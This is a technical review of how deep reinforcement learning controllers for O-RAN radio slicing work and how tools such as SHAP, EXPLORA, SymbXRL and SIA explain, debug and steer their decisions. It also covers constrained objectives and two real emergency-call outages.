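# Explainability and Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning in O-RAN and Other Safety-Critical Control

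## How learned controllers run a radio network, and what can go wrong

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that links phones and other devices to the operator's core network by radio. It consists mainly of base stations, each of which decides many times a second which devices may send or receive and how much spectrum each device gets. Equipment makers traditionally sold the base station as a single closed unit and wrote the rules for these decisions themselves. O-RAN is a set of specifications from an industry group, the O-RAN Alliance, that splits the RAN into parts with open interfaces so that software from different vendors can control it. Much of the research on such software uses deep reinforcement learning (DRL), in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high cumulative reward.

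Deep reinforcement learning suits radio networks because, as Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, it requires neither a list of the best action for each situation nor a complete mathematical model of traffic, movement and interference. But the resulting controller consists of numerical weights, which the people responsible for the network cannot read. Brik, Chergui and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN* that this limits the adoption of learned systems, because operators do not trust what they cannot follow. Engineers have tried to justify trust in these controllers by explaining their behaviour, replacing the neural network with readable rules, checking each action, using mathematical proof, and adopting the structured safety arguments used for aviation and road vehicles. How well each approach works depends on what the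 controller does and how it learned to do it.

### One control cycle

An O-RAN base station has three parts. The radio unit (O-RU) works with the antenna, the distributed unit (O-DU) schedules transmissions, and the central unit (O-CU) manages connections and signalling at a higher level. The software that controls them runs on the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), a platform with a fast version, the near-real-time RIC, and a slow version, the non-real-time RIC. Control applications are called xApps on the near-real-time RIC and rApps on the non-real-time RIC.

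*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) studied an xApp that illustrates the cycle well. The xApp controls a base station with 50 physical resource blocks (PRBs), the units of radio spectrum that the station shares out. The station serves three slices, which are virtual networks that each carry one kind of service: broadband for phones and video, low-latency for traffic that cannot wait, and machine-type for large numbers of simple devices such as sensors. The xApp sets how many PRBs each slice gets and which of three schedulers divides them among the slice's users. Round robin serves users in turn. Proportional fair weighs a user's current signal quality against the service that user has recently received. Waterfilling, in its classic form, gives more to the better channels.

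The base station starts each cycle by measuring the performance of each slice. This xApp uses three of these measures, called key performance indicators (KPIs): the transmission bitrate, the number of packets sent, and the size of the buffer in which data waits for transmission. The base station reports them over the E2 interface to the near-real-time RIC, which stores them. The xApp fetches the last ten measurements of each KPI for each slice, 90 numbers in all. One neural network compresses these numbers, and a second picks the action. The xApp puts the action into a control message, which passes through the RIC's internal message router and back over E2 to the O-DU. The O-DU applies the new division, the next reports show the effect, and the cycle repeats.

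All of this must happen within one loop of the near-real-time RIC, which takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. Lu and colleagues point out that reports reach the RIC only after sampling, aggregation and transport delay, so the xApp acts on a slightly old and rather coarse picture of the network.

The non-real-time RIC runs control loops longer than a second and covers a wider area than the near-real-time RIC. According to Fiandrino and colleagues, it handles thousands of devices, while the near-real-time RIC handles tens to hundreds of network nodes. The non-real-time RIC collects aggregated measurements over the O1 interface and supports the training and management of models. The A1 interface connects it to the near-real-time RIC and carries policy guidance, additional information and machine-learning models. For instance, an rApp that predicts a stadium will fill at seven o'clock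 could send a policy over A1 to prioritize the low-latency slice that evening, and leave the xApp to divide the PRBs from moment to moment.

| Application | Where it runs | Time per loop | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time RIC | Over 1 s | Long-term resource planning, guidance to xApps |
| xApp | Near-real-time RIC | 10 ms to 1 s | Resource shares, handover, traffic steering |
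| dApp | Inside the O-CU or O-DU | Under 10 ms | Scheduling of single transmissions, beam management |

The dApp is still a research proposal, and current O-RAN specifications do not include it as a regular tier of control.

### What the controller learns

Reinforcement learning describes a control problem as a Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the controller observes a state $s_t$, here the recent KPIs of the three slices, and takes an action $a_t$, here three PRB counts and three schedulers. The network moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action, and the controller receives a reward $r_t$, a single number. The rule that maps the observed state to an action is the policy, written $\pi$. (Because the reports are late and incomplete, the strictly correct model is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the controller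 has to infer the state from what it has seen so far.)

The reward is where the operator's wishes enter. In the slicing xApp it is a weighted sum over the slices:

$$r_t = \sum_{l} w_l \, \bar{k}_l$$

Here $\bar{k}_l$ is the average, over the last ten measurements, of the one KPI used for slice $l$, and $w_l$ is the weight of that slice. The KPI is bitrate for the broadband slice and the number of packets for the machine-type slice. For the low-latency slice, it is the size of the buffer, which stands in for delay and has a negative weight because data in a longer queue waits longer.

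An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the KPIs are broadband bitrate, machine-type packets and low-latency buffer, each scaled from −1 to 1, with weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. A division that favours broadband gives KPIs of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, for a reward of 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. A division that protects the low-latency slice gives 0.3, 0.2 and −0.6, for a reward of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the reward favours neither. Doubling the broadband weight makes the first division score higher, by 1.5 to 1.0, while doubling only the low-latency weight makes the second score higher, by 1.0 to 0.5. Fiandrino and colleagues accordingly examined two versions of the agent, one with weights for high throughput and one with weights for low latency. Lu and colleagues reviewed experiments with alternative rewards and likewise concluded that the choice and weighting of terms can change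 the learned behaviour substantially.

A controller that only chased the next reward would do badly, because an action now affects the queues later. Training therefore aims at the expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value; with $\gamma = 0.99$ it keeps about 90%. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance may bring: traffic, movement, radio conditions, and the policy's own random choices.

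The slicing xApp learned its policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training changes its weights directly to increase the return. After the agent tries an action, the outcome is compared with an estimate from a second network, the critic, of the usual return from that state. The outcome minus this estimate is the action's advantage $\hat{A}_t$. Training shifts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable in similar states and those with a negative advantage less probable. This method doesn't require equations for how the radio network responds, because the policy is learned from a large sample of tries.

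Large shifts are risky, because one unlucky batch of experience can wreck a policy that worked. PPO limits them by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and that an action with a probability of 0.10 turned out well. Raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further brings nothing more, so the update has no incentive to go on. This keeps training steady. It puts no limit on what the finished policy may do to the network.

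O-RAN requires developers to train any learned xApp or rApp offline before deploying it. For the two slicing agents, Fiandrino and colleagues report that collecting data on Colosseum, a large wireless network emulator, took two and a half months, and training then took 10 to 15 hours on a single graphics processor. They warn that actions that were optimal on the training data may do poorly in a live network with different traffic and a different layout.

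### Limits on the average and limits at every step

Operators have promises to keep as well as a score to raise. The service level agreement (SLA) of a slice states the performance promised to it, say a delay of at most 10 milliseconds. An engineer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the delay is too long, but then has to guess the size of the penalty, and a guess on the low side produces a controller that finds it worthwhile to break the promise. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It adds a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$, which is never negative, and a limit $d$, and sets the problem

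$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

The usual solution is to let the training procedure adjust the penalty. A multiplier on the cost rises as long as the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is comfortably below it. Lu and colleagues state that the limit holds only in expectation and only once training has converged, so intermediate policies may exceed it.

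A policy can satisfy a constraint in expectation and still exceed the limit often. Suppose the delay under a policy is 5 milliseconds in four of every five control intervals and 25 milliseconds in the fifth. The average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 milliseconds, which is under a limit of 10. (In the notation above, with the delay as the cost and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is $d = 1{,}000$ and the policy's expected cost is 900.) But the delay exceeds 10 milliseconds in every fifth interval, which at two intervals a second is 1,440 breaches an hour.

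The breaches may also come all at once. A policy that achieves 6 milliseconds in nine hours out of ten and 40 milliseconds in the tenth averages 9.4 milliseconds, so it also passes. If the tenth hour is when the stadium empties, good performance in the other nine does little to help users of the low-latency slice during that hour.

A per-step limit instead requires $c(s_t, a_t) \le d$ at every step $t$, for every random outcome. Engineers can approach this within the cumulative formulation by changing the cost. If the cost is 1 when the delay exceeds 10 milliseconds and 0 otherwise, the constraint limits how *often* breaches occur. Setting the limit to zero forbids them, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. However, training on samples can rarely establish that the average is exactly zero. Lu and colleagues also list risk-sensitive objectives such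 as the conditional value-at-risk, which averages over only the worst share of outcomes. For the first policy above, the average delay in the worst fifth of outcomes is 25 milliseconds, which at least makes the problem visible.

A controller also cannot always meet a step-by-step limit on delay, because delay depends partly on demand. When the slices together need more than 50 PRBs can carry, no policy can keep every delay under 10 milliseconds. A controller can always respect a limit on its own commands, such as never giving the low-latency slice fewer than eight PRBs, but whoever chooses that minimum has to judge whether it is enough.

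### Why the trained policy is opaque

The xApp contains no rule that an engineer could check to learn why it has just taken PRBs from the low-latency slice. Neural networks in general lack such rules, but Fiandrino and colleagues identify three features of O-RAN controllers that make their decisions even harder to explain.

The first is the compression of the inputs. Raw network measurements are numerous and noisy, and training an agent on all of them would take impractically long. The slicing xApp therefore passes its 90 measurements through an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to represent data in fewer numbers, and the agent receives only nine. None of the nine is a bitrate or a queue length, so an explanation tool that scores the agent's inputs might correctly report that the fourth number mattered most without showing whether the broadband buffer was full.

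The network's current state can also depend on the controller's past actions. The low-latency slice's buffer may be short because demand is low, or because the last action gave that slice 20 PRBs. The current action will also affect the next state, which the controller will use to choose its next action. This feedback makes it hard to tell which earlier event led to a given decision.

The third difficulty is that each action has several parts. If the xApp allocates all 50 PRBs in whole blocks, there are 1,326 ways to divide them among three slices and 27 ways to assign the schedulers, which makes 35,802 possible actions. If the broadband bitrate drops after an action that changed both the division and the scheduler, the cause could be either change alone or the combination. Many explanation methods were developed for controllers that set one thing at a time, such as the quality of a video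 stream.

According to Fiandrino and colleagues, this opacity makes faults harder to trace, decisions harder to predict, and the controller more vulnerable to attack. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports reducing this opacity by turning learned xApps for slicing and handover into compact formulas and rules on a live 5G testbed with several cells.

### Explanation, interpretability, safety and assurance

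Discussions of trust in learned controllers tend to run four ideas together. Suppose that the xApp cuts the low-latency slice from 12 PRBs to 3. An *explanation* is an account of why it did so, such as that the broadband buffer had grown and that the policy usually shifts PRBs in that situation. When someone produces the account from outside, without changing the policy, it is a post-hoc explanation, and it may be wrong. *Interpretability*, in the sense that matters for control, belongs to the policy itself: people can read the rule that runs the system, and no separate account is necessary. (Usage varies. Fiandrino and colleagues take interpretability to concern a model's internal design, and explainability to be the wider notion that includes it.)

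*Safety* concerns the consequences of a decision, such as whether 3 PRBs are enough for the traffic that cannot wait, regardless of whether anyone understands the decision. The rule "give the low-latency slice whatever broadband leaves over" is easy to understand but would be dangerous on a busy evening. An unreadable neural network might do no harm if a separate component refused every allocation below a fixed minimum. *Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A controller can be safe without assurance, but an operator deciding whether to switch it on would have no way to know that.

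### When radio control bears on safety

Most mistakes by a slicing controller cause only minor inconvenience, such as a lower-resolution video or a slower download. A mistake becomes a safety problem when someone's life or health depends on the connection, as with an emergency call, a fire crew's radios, or a remotely controlled machine. Two recent outages show the danger of losing such connections, though neither involved a learned controller.

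On 18 September 2025, Nokia engineers were upgrading eighteen firewalls for Optus, Australia's second-largest carrier. After fifteen successful upgrades, an engineer isolated the sixteenth firewall as a precaution, but nobody had diverted its traffic. Ordinary calls were rerouted automatically, but emergency calls were not. For almost 14 hours, about three quarters of calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, failed in the affected states and territories, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a commentary on Kerry Schott's independent review. In *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, James Chisholm, a senior official speaking for the government's communications department, said over 600 calls were blocked and linked the failure to three deaths. A later Reuters report, *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures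 in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025), gives two deaths. Australia's communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has since taken Optus to court.

Schott listed ten mistakes and attributed them to a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects, with some justification, that one of the ten was correctly following a procedure that three reviewers had approved. Whichever reading is right, some of the details are relevant to automated control. Alarms went off, but Nokia's engineers thought theirs were a side effect of the upgrade. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the collapse in a few regions, much as an average delay can hide the bad intervals. Emergency calls timed out after 10 seconds, compared with 150 to 600 seconds at other Australian carriers, because Optus had shortened the timer to fix an earlier problem with emergency calls on one phone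 model.

In the American case, AT&T Mobility made a network change on 22 February 2024 that contained an equipment configuration error. Three minutes later, the network entered "protect mode" and disconnected every device, causing a nationwide outage. The outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to the emergency number 911, according to the *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* by the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator. Android Authority, quoting the report, says engineers reversed the change within two hours but needed more than 12 hours to restore full service, because the devices all tried to register again at once and overwhelmed the systems that admit them. The outage also hit FirstNet, the national network for police, fire and ambulance crews. Auditors at the Department of Commerce OIG judged the risk to the crews' readiness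 significant in *February 2024 FirstNet Authority’s NPSBN Outage Raised a Significant Risk* (2024).

Both outages started with a change to a running network, and after the second the FCC issued a notice reminding carriers that configuration changes need careful preparation and planning. An xApp that divides PRBs affects far less of a network than a firewall or a nationwide configuration does. But it can give a slice no PRBs, since the permitted range starts at zero, and if that slice carries emergency calls or the commands to a machine, the people who depend on it lose their connection in that cell. The xApp also changes a base station's configuration in every control cycle. At two cycles a second, that is 172,800 changes a day, too many for engineers to review individually before they take effect.

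## The case for explaining a trained controller after the fact

Engineers have good reasons to keep a slicing xApp that works well, even if they cannot follow its decisions. Collecting its training data took months, and learned controllers now outperform hand-designed ones in a range of networking tasks, as Patel, Han and colleagues point out in *Agua* (2025). With post-hoc explanation, the same neural network still picks every action, so its performance does not change. A second program records the network's inputs and outputs and turns them into an account that engineers can read.

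Such an account can answer practical questions. In *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of explanation methods for slicing, Guo, Zhong and colleagues suggest that an operator might ask, for example, under what traffic the policy will take capacity from one slice to protect another, or what would have had to change to reverse a particular decision. Patel and colleagues show engineers using the answers to debug odd behaviour, notice that network conditions have drifted from the training data, and choose retraining data.

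An explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful in this way. An engineer who follows it may find a badly designed reward, and loses only a few hours if it leads nowhere. But a wrong explanation can do real harm if it is used to declare a controller safe.

### How feature attribution works

The best-known explanation methods give each input a score for how much it contributed to a decision. One of them, SHAP, takes its scores from the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's payoff fairly among its players. In SHAP the players are the inputs, or features, and the payoff is the model's output. Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues, in *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of player $i$ as

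$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{|N|-1}{|C|}^{-1}\left[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $C is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The payoff $v(C)$ is the change in the output when the features in $C$ take their actual values and the rest stay at some baseline, such as their averages. The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds to $C$. The formula averages this over all groups of the same size, and then over the sizes.

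A hypothetical controller decides how many PRBs to give the broadband slice based on two inputs, the length of the slice's buffer and its users' signal quality. At one moment, the buffer is unusually long and the signal is unusually good.

| Inputs at their actual values | PRBs for broadband | Payoff $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 0 |
| Buffer only | 30 | 10 |
| Signal only | 16 | −4 |
| Both | 34 | 14 |

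Adding the buffer to the empty group changes the allocation by 10, and adding it after the signal changes it by 14 − (−4) = 18. The buffer's Shapley value is the average of these changes, 14. For the signal, the two changes are −4 and 14 − 10 = 4, so its Shapley value is 0. Shapley values always add up to the total change from the baseline, which here is 14.

The zero is correct by the formula, but it misleads an engineer because this controller uses signal quality all the time. When the buffer is short, a good signal means fewer PRBs are enough, and when the buffer is long, it means extra PRBs carry a lot of data. The two effects cancel in the average.

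LIME, the other widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, typically a linear regression, and uses the coefficients as the scores. Like SHAP, it needs no access to the inside of the neural network.

Both methods have to run the neural network many times to produce one explanation. Two features form four groups, but nine form 512, and the slicing xApp's 90 raw measurements would form about $10^{27}$. Software therefore tests only a sample of the groups, which is faster but less accurate. Ruggeri and colleagues at Ericsson and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology used such sampling in a simulated mobile network where three antennas each learn their own tilt. They treat the antennas, rather than the features, as the players. To measure what one antenna contributes, they run the same simulation with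 and without it, and average the difference over several groupings of the others. This average is the antenna's score, and a low score may mean that the antenna has learned a poor policy.

### Why feature scores reveal little about the slicing xApp

Fiandrino and colleagues tried SHAP on both versions of their slicing agent before they built EXPLORA. SHAP precisely identified which of the agent's inputs mattered most for each action, but those inputs are the autoencoder's nine compressed numbers, not KPIs. SHAP was also slow, taking 26 hours to explain an experiment with four or more users even on powerful graphics processors.

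Feature scores have a further weakness in any controller that plans ahead. Guo and colleagues note that an action may be valuable because it is expected to relieve congestion later, and a score for each present input does not capture that. *CrystalBox*, by Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, addresses this for controllers whose reward is a sum of separate terms. It explains an action by the future reward expected from each term. For the slicing agent, it would give one figure each for broadband bitrate, machine-type packets and the low-latency buffer.

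A decision tree is another candidate, since anyone can follow the series of yes-or-no questions that leads to its answer. Fiandrino and colleagues trained an ensemble of trees to predict the agent's action from its nine inputs. Across six configurations, the trees predicted between 19% and 59% of actions correctly. Exact prediction is a strict test when there are tens of thousands of possible actions, because a tree that predicts 35 PRBs when the agent chose 36 is counted as wrong. But even in the best configuration, the trees mispredicted about two in five actions, which is too many for them to substitute for the agent.

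Better-fitting trees can be too big to read. Patel and colleagues used Trustee, an existing tool, to turn a learned video-streaming controller into a tree with 195 decision nodes, or 61 after pruning. To see why the controller had picked a low video quality while its buffer was recovering, a reader had to follow seven conditions on buffer levels, chunk sizes and upcoming video qualities at different moments.

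### A graph of actions and their effects

EXPLORA, from 2023, explains an agent's actions using the KPIs that the base station reports a moment after each one. These KPIs are readable even if the inputs compressed by the autoencoder are not. The tool builds a graph in which each node is an action the agent has taken, along with the KPI values that followed it for each slice. An arrow joins each action to the one that came next.

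At one point in the experiment, the agent gives 36 PRBs to broadband, 3 to machine-type and 11 to low-latency traffic, and chooses a scheduler for each slice. EXPLORA adds a node for this action to its graph and attaches the bitrates, packet counts and buffer sizes from the next 250 milliseconds. The agent then keeps the same PRB allocation but changes all three schedulers, so EXPLORA adds a second node and an arrow between them. When the agent returns to the first combination, EXPLORA adds the new measurements to the existing node. Over time, each node builds up a distribution of the measurements that follow its action.

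EXPLORA then sorts the arrows into four classes, according to whether the agent kept only the PRB division, only the schedulers, both, or neither. It computes how the KPIs changed for each arrow and fits a decision tree that predicts the arrow's class from those changes. Predicting the class is much easier than imitating the agent, because there are four possible answers instead of tens of thousands. The branches of the tree serve as the explanation.

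Fiandrino and colleagues tested EXPLORA on Colosseum in an emulated city network with 42 users and seven base stations, placed as in a real deployment in Rome. Each run lasted 30 minutes. In the main traffic profile, broadband users received a steady 4 Mbit/s, and the other two slices received light, irregular traffic. EXPLORA took 2.3 seconds on average to build the graph and produce its explanations.

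In the high-throughput agent's tree, keeping the PRB division was associated with a steady bitrate and only small changes in the other KPIs. Keeping the schedulers while changing the PRB division was associated with falls in bitrate and packets sent, which surprised the researchers. About half of all transitions changed both settings, and only around 5% changed neither.

These facts about the agent are useful, but they describe consequences. Fiandrino and colleagues write that the agent uses a certain kind of transition *to* reduce the bitrate, which suggests a purpose, but the tree shows only that the transition and the reduction occur together. If demand falls and the agent reacts by moving PRBs, the bitrate will drop regardless of the move. An engineer could determine whether the move caused the drop by replaying the same traffic with a different action.

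### Logical descriptions

EXPLORA's nodes are exact settings, so 36 PRBs and 35 PRBs count as different actions, and the graph becomes hard to read as it grows. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025), a later project from the same research institute in Madrid, describes states and actions in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Its tool, SymbXRL, turns each number into a predicate that gives its direction of change and rough size. For instance, inc(users, Q4) means the number of users has risen and is now in the highest quarter of the values seen so far. A categorical setting becomes a predicate such as toPF, for a switch to the proportional fair scheduler.

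SymbXRL counts how often each description occurs and how often certain actions coincide with certain KPI changes. It also draws a knowledge graph in which nodes are symbolic actions and arrows show how often each transition occurs. For the slicing agent, this graph has at most 180 nodes, compared with 31,752 for EXPLORA, which is the number of exact settings that give every slice at least one PRB. The graph is smaller partly because SymbXRL uses coarser categories and partly because it describes each slice separately, so a single node no longer records what all three slices received together. Duttagupta and colleagues acknowledge that turning numbers into categories can lose detail, and they advise choosing the categories with a specific question in mind.

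The method showed that the slicing agent trained for low latency was hardly better at keeping the low-latency buffer short than the one trained for high throughput. An operator would want to know this, because picking the low-latency version by its name would have brought much less benefit than expected. Duttagupta and colleagues conclude that changing the weights is not enough to tune the agent.

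Patel and colleagues move further from numbers, explaining decisions in phrases an engineer might use. Their tool, Agua, starts with a list of concepts for each application, such as "rapidly depleting buffer", which a large language model drafts from survey papers and an operator edits. Agua then trains a substitute model in two stages. The first estimates how far each concept applies to the current input, and the second adds up the weighted concepts to reproduce the controller's output. For the video controller that chose a low quality, "extreme network degradation" had the largest weight. The substitute matched the original's outputs 93% to 99% of the time in video streaming, congestion control and the detection of flooding attacks. But it can only explain a decision with the concepts on its list, and Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst object in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability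 in AI-Driven Network Functions* that Agua has no way to check that the list is complete. Separate tests are needed to establish whether explanations of any of these kinds are accurate, or help the people who read them.

Surveys classify such tools differently. Lu and colleagues put SymbXRL among methods that make the policy more transparent. In normal use, however, the neural network still makes the decisions and SymbXRL describes them in logical terms afterwards, so its explanations are post hoc. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, the readable rules make the decisions.

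### Describing a forecast as well as the present

Some controllers receive forecasts along with current measurements. A controller can learn how its own actions affect a buffer, but it cannot control how much bandwidth a passing train will leave, so a bandwidth forecast helps it act in time. The operator then also needs to know whether the controller uses the forecast at all. Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, extended the logical approach to answer this question.

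SIA describes each KPI in three parts. In the paper's example, throughput has just risen from 12.3 to 15.7 Mbit/s. SIA treats a value as constant if it changes by less than 5%, and this increase is 27.6%, so the first part is "increasing". The new value falls between the 60th and 80th percentiles of earlier throughputs, so the second part is "high".

For the third part, SIA fits a straight line to the forecast for the next four steps (14.9, 13.2, 11.8 and 9.7 Mbit/s). The least-squares slope is −1.70 Mbit/s per step (the paper prints −1.68, which does not change the result). This slope is at the 23rd percentile of the slopes SIA has recorded, and anything below the 40th counts as "dropping". The full description is inc(tput, High, Dropping), which means that throughput has risen to a high level but is forecast to fall.

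All the categories are relative to the past. By construction, about 40% of forecasts count as dropping, even in a network where throughput mostly rises. A "low" buffer is short for that network but could still be long enough to break the SLA. An operator who cares about a particular limit would have to make it one of the category boundaries.

SIA keeps a separate graph for each KPI. The nodes are the symbolic descriptions, of which there are at most 3 × 5 × 3 = 45. The arrows are the agent's actions, and each records how often the action occurred and what reward it brought. The slicing agent has nine KPIs, three for each slice, so it needs at most 405 nodes. A single graph of all their combinations could need $45^9$, or more than 700 trillion. But separate graphs don't show how KPIs combine, so the invented controller above, which treats a good signal in opposite ways depending on the buffer,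 would look inconsistent in the graph for signal quality.

From these graphs SIA computes an Influence Score for each KPI whenever the agent acts. For KPI $k$ in symbolic state $s_k$, it looks up how often the agent has chosen each action $a$ in that state:

$$P_k(a \mid s_k) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(a, s_k)}{\mathrm{count}(s_k)}.$$

The average of these distributions over all the KPIs is the baseline $P_\emptyset(a)$. The score is

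$$IS_k = \left[\sum_a P_k(a \mid s_k)\,\log\frac{P_k(a \mid s_k)}{P_\emptyset(a)}\right] \times \delta(a_t, a_k^*).$$

The term in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. $\delta$ compares the agent's action $a_t$ with $a_k^*$, the most common action in the KPI's current state. When actions are quantities such as bitrates, $\delta$ equals 1 if the two actions are the same and shrinks towards 0 as the difference between them grows.

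Suppose a video controller can either lower the quality or keep it. It has lowered the quality 90% of the time when throughput was in its present state and 20% of the time when the buffer was in its present state, so the baseline is 55%. The divergences, with natural logarithms, are 0.29 for throughput and 0.26 for the buffer. If the controller now lowers the quality, throughput keeps its full 0.29 because its state usually goes with that choice. The buffer's state usually goes with the opposite choice, so its score might be halved to 0.13. SIA would then report throughput as the main influence.

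The score measures how distinctive a KPI is, which is not quite the same as how much it matters. If both states had coincided with lower quality 90% of the time, the baseline would also be 90%, so both divergences and both scores would be zero. The case for lowering the quality would be stronger than before, but SIA would show no influence from either KPI.

### Faults that the explanations exposed

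The best evidence for post-hoc explanation is the design faults engineers have found with it. Jabbari and colleagues tested SIA on three agents and found such faults in two of them, a video-streaming controller and a scheduler for a base station that serves several users at once through many antennas. The third agent was the slicing xApp from the EXPLORA study.

The video controller came in two versions, with and without bandwidth forecasts. The version with forecasts spent 11% of its time at the highest quality, against 3% for the other, but its average bitrate was only 1.8% higher. To see what it was using, the researchers computed the mutual information between each input and the agent's actions, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

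$$MI(k;a) = \sum_{s_k} P(s_k) \sum_{a} P_k(a \mid s_k)\,\log\frac{P_k(a \mid s_k)}{P(a)}.$$

Here $P(s_k)$ and $P(a)$ are the overall frequencies of the state and the action. For bandwidth, the most informative values were the forecasts one and two steps ahead, which made sense. For throughput, the most informative value was the measurement from two steps earlier, which was odd because the latest one should be more useful. The agent received eight values for each quantity, in different layouts. The bandwidth list had three past values, one current and four future, while the throughput list had seven past and one current. The sixth value was therefore a forecast in the bandwidth list but an old measurement in the throughput list. Jabbari and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a pattern of positions from the bandwidth list and wrongly applied it to the throughput list.

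They rebuilt the inputs so that related quantities all had seven past values, one current value and four future values. Compared with the agent without forecasts, the redesigned agent had a 9% higher average bitrate and a 3.4% higher reward. The new layout may not account for all of the improvement, because the redesign also added forecasts of throughput and delay and switched to a different forecasting model. But the explanation led the researchers to a fault that nobody had noticed from the reward alone.

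The scheduler's fault was in its reward. Half of the reward was the amount of data sent, and the other half was Jain's index, a measure of fairness. The index is 1 when all users have received equal amounts of data, and falls as the shares become more unequal. The reward calculated the index from the total each user had received since the start. If one of two users gets 10 units at the beginning and the other gets none, the index is 0.5. If both have already received 1,000 units, the same allocation gives an index of 0.99998. Soon after the start, the agent's actions therefore had almost no effect on the fairness half of its reward.

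SIA's graph of the agent's actions showed the problem. The scheduler's users fall into groups, and serving different groups at the same time causes interference. In most time steps only one group was present, so the agent had no real choice. In the 17% of steps with several groups, it diverted resources from the group with the best channels 72% of the time, causing interference it should have avoided. Jabbari and colleagues traced this to the frozen fairness term, which left the agent pursuing short-term throughput. A list of the most important inputs would not have shown the problem, because nothing was wrong with the inputs.

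### Explanations at the speed of the control loop

An explanation for debugging can take all night on the non-real-time RIC. But Lu and colleagues point out that an explanation that accompanies each action on the near-real-time RIC has to fit into the control loop. SIA takes 0.65 milliseconds on average to describe the KPIs, update the graphs and compute the scores. On the same task, SHAP took 141 milliseconds and LIME took 159, which is fast enough for the slower loops but far too slow for a 10-millisecond loop.

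The 141 milliseconds is SHAP's time for a single decision, while the 26 hours it took in the EXPLORA study covered a whole experiment. A half-hour run with an action every 250 milliseconds contains 7,200 decisions, so if SHAP explained all of them, each took about 13 seconds. This is still about 90 times as long as in the later study, but that study used a different agent, and SHAP's running time depends heavily on how many altered inputs it tries. The speed advantages in the two papers are therefore not comparable. The outputs also differ, since EXPLORA summarized an entire run in 2.3 seconds and SIA produces a set of scores for one action in 0.65 milliseconds.

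Lu and colleagues describe another way to save time, by putting attention layers in the controller itself. These layers compute a weight for each input as part of the decision, and engineers can read the weights as a rough explanation with almost no extra computation. In one vehicular slicing study, the researchers trained the attention layer on Shapley values computed offline, so that its weights would resemble the slower Shapley explanation. But the controller has to be built this way from the start, so this method cannot explain a policy that already exists.

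Jabbari and colleagues list practical limits of SIA. Its graphs are nearly empty at first, so early explanations rest on few observations unless engineers fill the graphs from old records. Using fewer than three categories makes the explanations too general, and using more than seven prolongs the period when the graphs are nearly empty. Forecast errors affect the explanation when they move a value into another category, which happens more easily for stable KPIs because their categories are narrow.

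### From explaining actions to replacing them

A record of which actions led to which results can also be used to correct the agent. Fiandrino and colleagues call this action steering. They configured the RIC's internal message router to send each of the slicing xApp's control messages first to EXPLORA, which either forwards the message or replaces it with another action.

EXPLORA's main rule compares expected rewards. It looks up the KPIs that followed the proposed action in the past and computes their average reward. If this is below the average reward over the last 10 or 20 steps, EXPLORA looks at the actions that have previously followed the agent's last one and substitutes the best of them if its expected reward is higher. A variant of the rule picks the action with the highest expected bitrate instead. Steering raised the median bitrate by 4% and the bitrate at the tail of the distribution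 by 10%.

A third rule instead substitutes an action with a *lower* expected reward. On the low-latency agent, it shortened the longest buffers considerably and hardly changed the bitrate. This is strange because the agent's reward already penalises long buffers in the low-latency slice. The other two slices may still have dominated the total reward, which would fit what SymbXRL later showed about that agent.

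Later papers on steering reported larger gains. In simulation, *Enhancing AI Transparency* (Mhatre, Adelantado and colleagues, 2025) extended EXPLORA's rules to account for throughput and delay together. Duttagupta and colleagues used SymbXRL to raise the many-antenna scheduler's median cumulative reward by 11.76%, compared with 0.07% for Metis, an earlier tool based on decision trees. Steering also let a scheduler trained for 68 episodes perform as well as one trained for 205, which saved almost 14 hours of GPU time.

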